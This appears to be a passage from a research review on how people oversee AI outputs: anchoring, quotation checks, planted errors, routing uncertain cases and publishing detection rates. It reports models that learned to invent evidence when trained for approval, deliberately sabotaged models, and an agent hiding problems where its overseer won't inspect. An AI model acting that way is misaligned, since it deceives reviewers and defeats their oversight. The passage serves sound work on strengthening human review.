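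Recording a view before seeing an AI's answer isn't enough to keep people from being swayed by it. Every participant in the two studies by Recchia and colleagues recorded a view first, yet in the first study the probability they gave to the chatbot's answer rose from 53% to 81%. Many had good reason to change their minds, since they had started close to chance. No group saw the AI's answer first, so recording a view beforehand may still have helped a little.

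The reviewer's first judgement gives the developer a label that the assistant has not influenced, even if it does not change the final verdict. When that judgement and the assistant's disagree, the developer can send the case to another reviewer instead of training on the first reviewer's final verdict. This takes more time, and some users dislike systems that make them think before they see the answer.

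#### Evidence without a verdict

The fact-checking study gives the best support for this choice, but the benefit disappeared once raters had more practice. The study also concerned facts that people can look up. It may be harder to settle with a quotation whether an answer is deceptive or a plan is wise.

In that study, software checked that each quotation came word for word from the search results. This check matters if the assistant's training rewards approval, because the models in the experiment by Wen and colleagues learned to invent evidence. It does not stop an assistant from leaving out quotations that contradict what it says. It would be safer to get some of the evidence from a source that gains nothing from approval, just as checking a vehicle register can reveal a misread number plate.

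#### Planted errors

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that if a reviewer misses errors planted among a model's outputs, the organisation could offer the reviewer a break, a different task or more training. The developer would have to remove the planted outputs before using the labels to train a model.

Wen and colleagues tested a method that identified the faulty output of a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly, but did no better than chance on errors that arose from ordinary training for approval. The method was software, but people could have the same difficulty. A reviewer who catches every artificial error may therefore still miss the persuasive errors that ordinary training produces.

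It also helps to plant real errors that experts have found in the current model's work, and to replace them after each round of training. This will become more difficult as models improve if, as Jain and colleagues expect, reliable right answers become harder to get from experts.

#### Fewer and harder cases for people

Sending people only the cases where the AI is unsure raised accuracy in the fact-checking study. But the method relies on the AI being unsure when it is wrong. The published figures imply that the AI made about 236 errors, about 125 of them in sentences it had judged confidently. No rater would have seen these, so even perfect raters could have corrected only 47% of the AI's errors.

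Other tests found little or no gain. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tried the approach on 1,586 questions. Accuracy rose from 68.9% to 69.3%, a difference the study was too small to confirm. On tests of deception, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and pairings. Even with the best rule for each combination, the average result was 0.3 points below using the better of the person and the AI.

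Choosing well between human and AI judgements could still improve accuracy. In Shi and colleagues' data, people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, so someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78.0%, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. The two models' errors also overlapped more with each other than either model's did with people's. A second AI would therefore be a poorer substitute for a human reviewer than its accuracy suggests.

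Harder cases also call for different help, because the AI's advice is less reliable there. Xu and colleagues showed people the two likeliest answers to questions on which the AI was unsure. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the AI was right, but the 5.3-point rise when it was wrong could be due to chance. Dividing the task into parts did not help with deception. For example, the AI might divide a conversation into questions about gardening advice and include none about whether the speaker was being deceptive.

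A developer can limit the damage from confident errors by also sending people a random sample of confident cases. The sample would catch only a few of the errors, but it would show how common they are.

#### Published detection rates

*READY or Not* (2026) proposes that organisations report the measured reliability, reviewing burden and cost of a particular combination of people and AI, instead of certifying the AI alone. For a reviewer of AI outputs, the useful figures are *d*, *r* and the accuracy of always accepting the AI's verdict. Without the last figure, readers cannot tell whether the reviewer adds anything. An average across all tasks could also hide a fall like the one on unsafe plans.

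Publishing too much detail could be risky. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent that can predict what its overseer won't inspect could hide problems there. A developer could instead publish the overall rates and show the missed errors only to outside auditors.

The figures also become outdated when reviewers gain practice or the developer retrains the model. A published rate therefore needs a date and a model version, and the developer should measure it again after each round of training.
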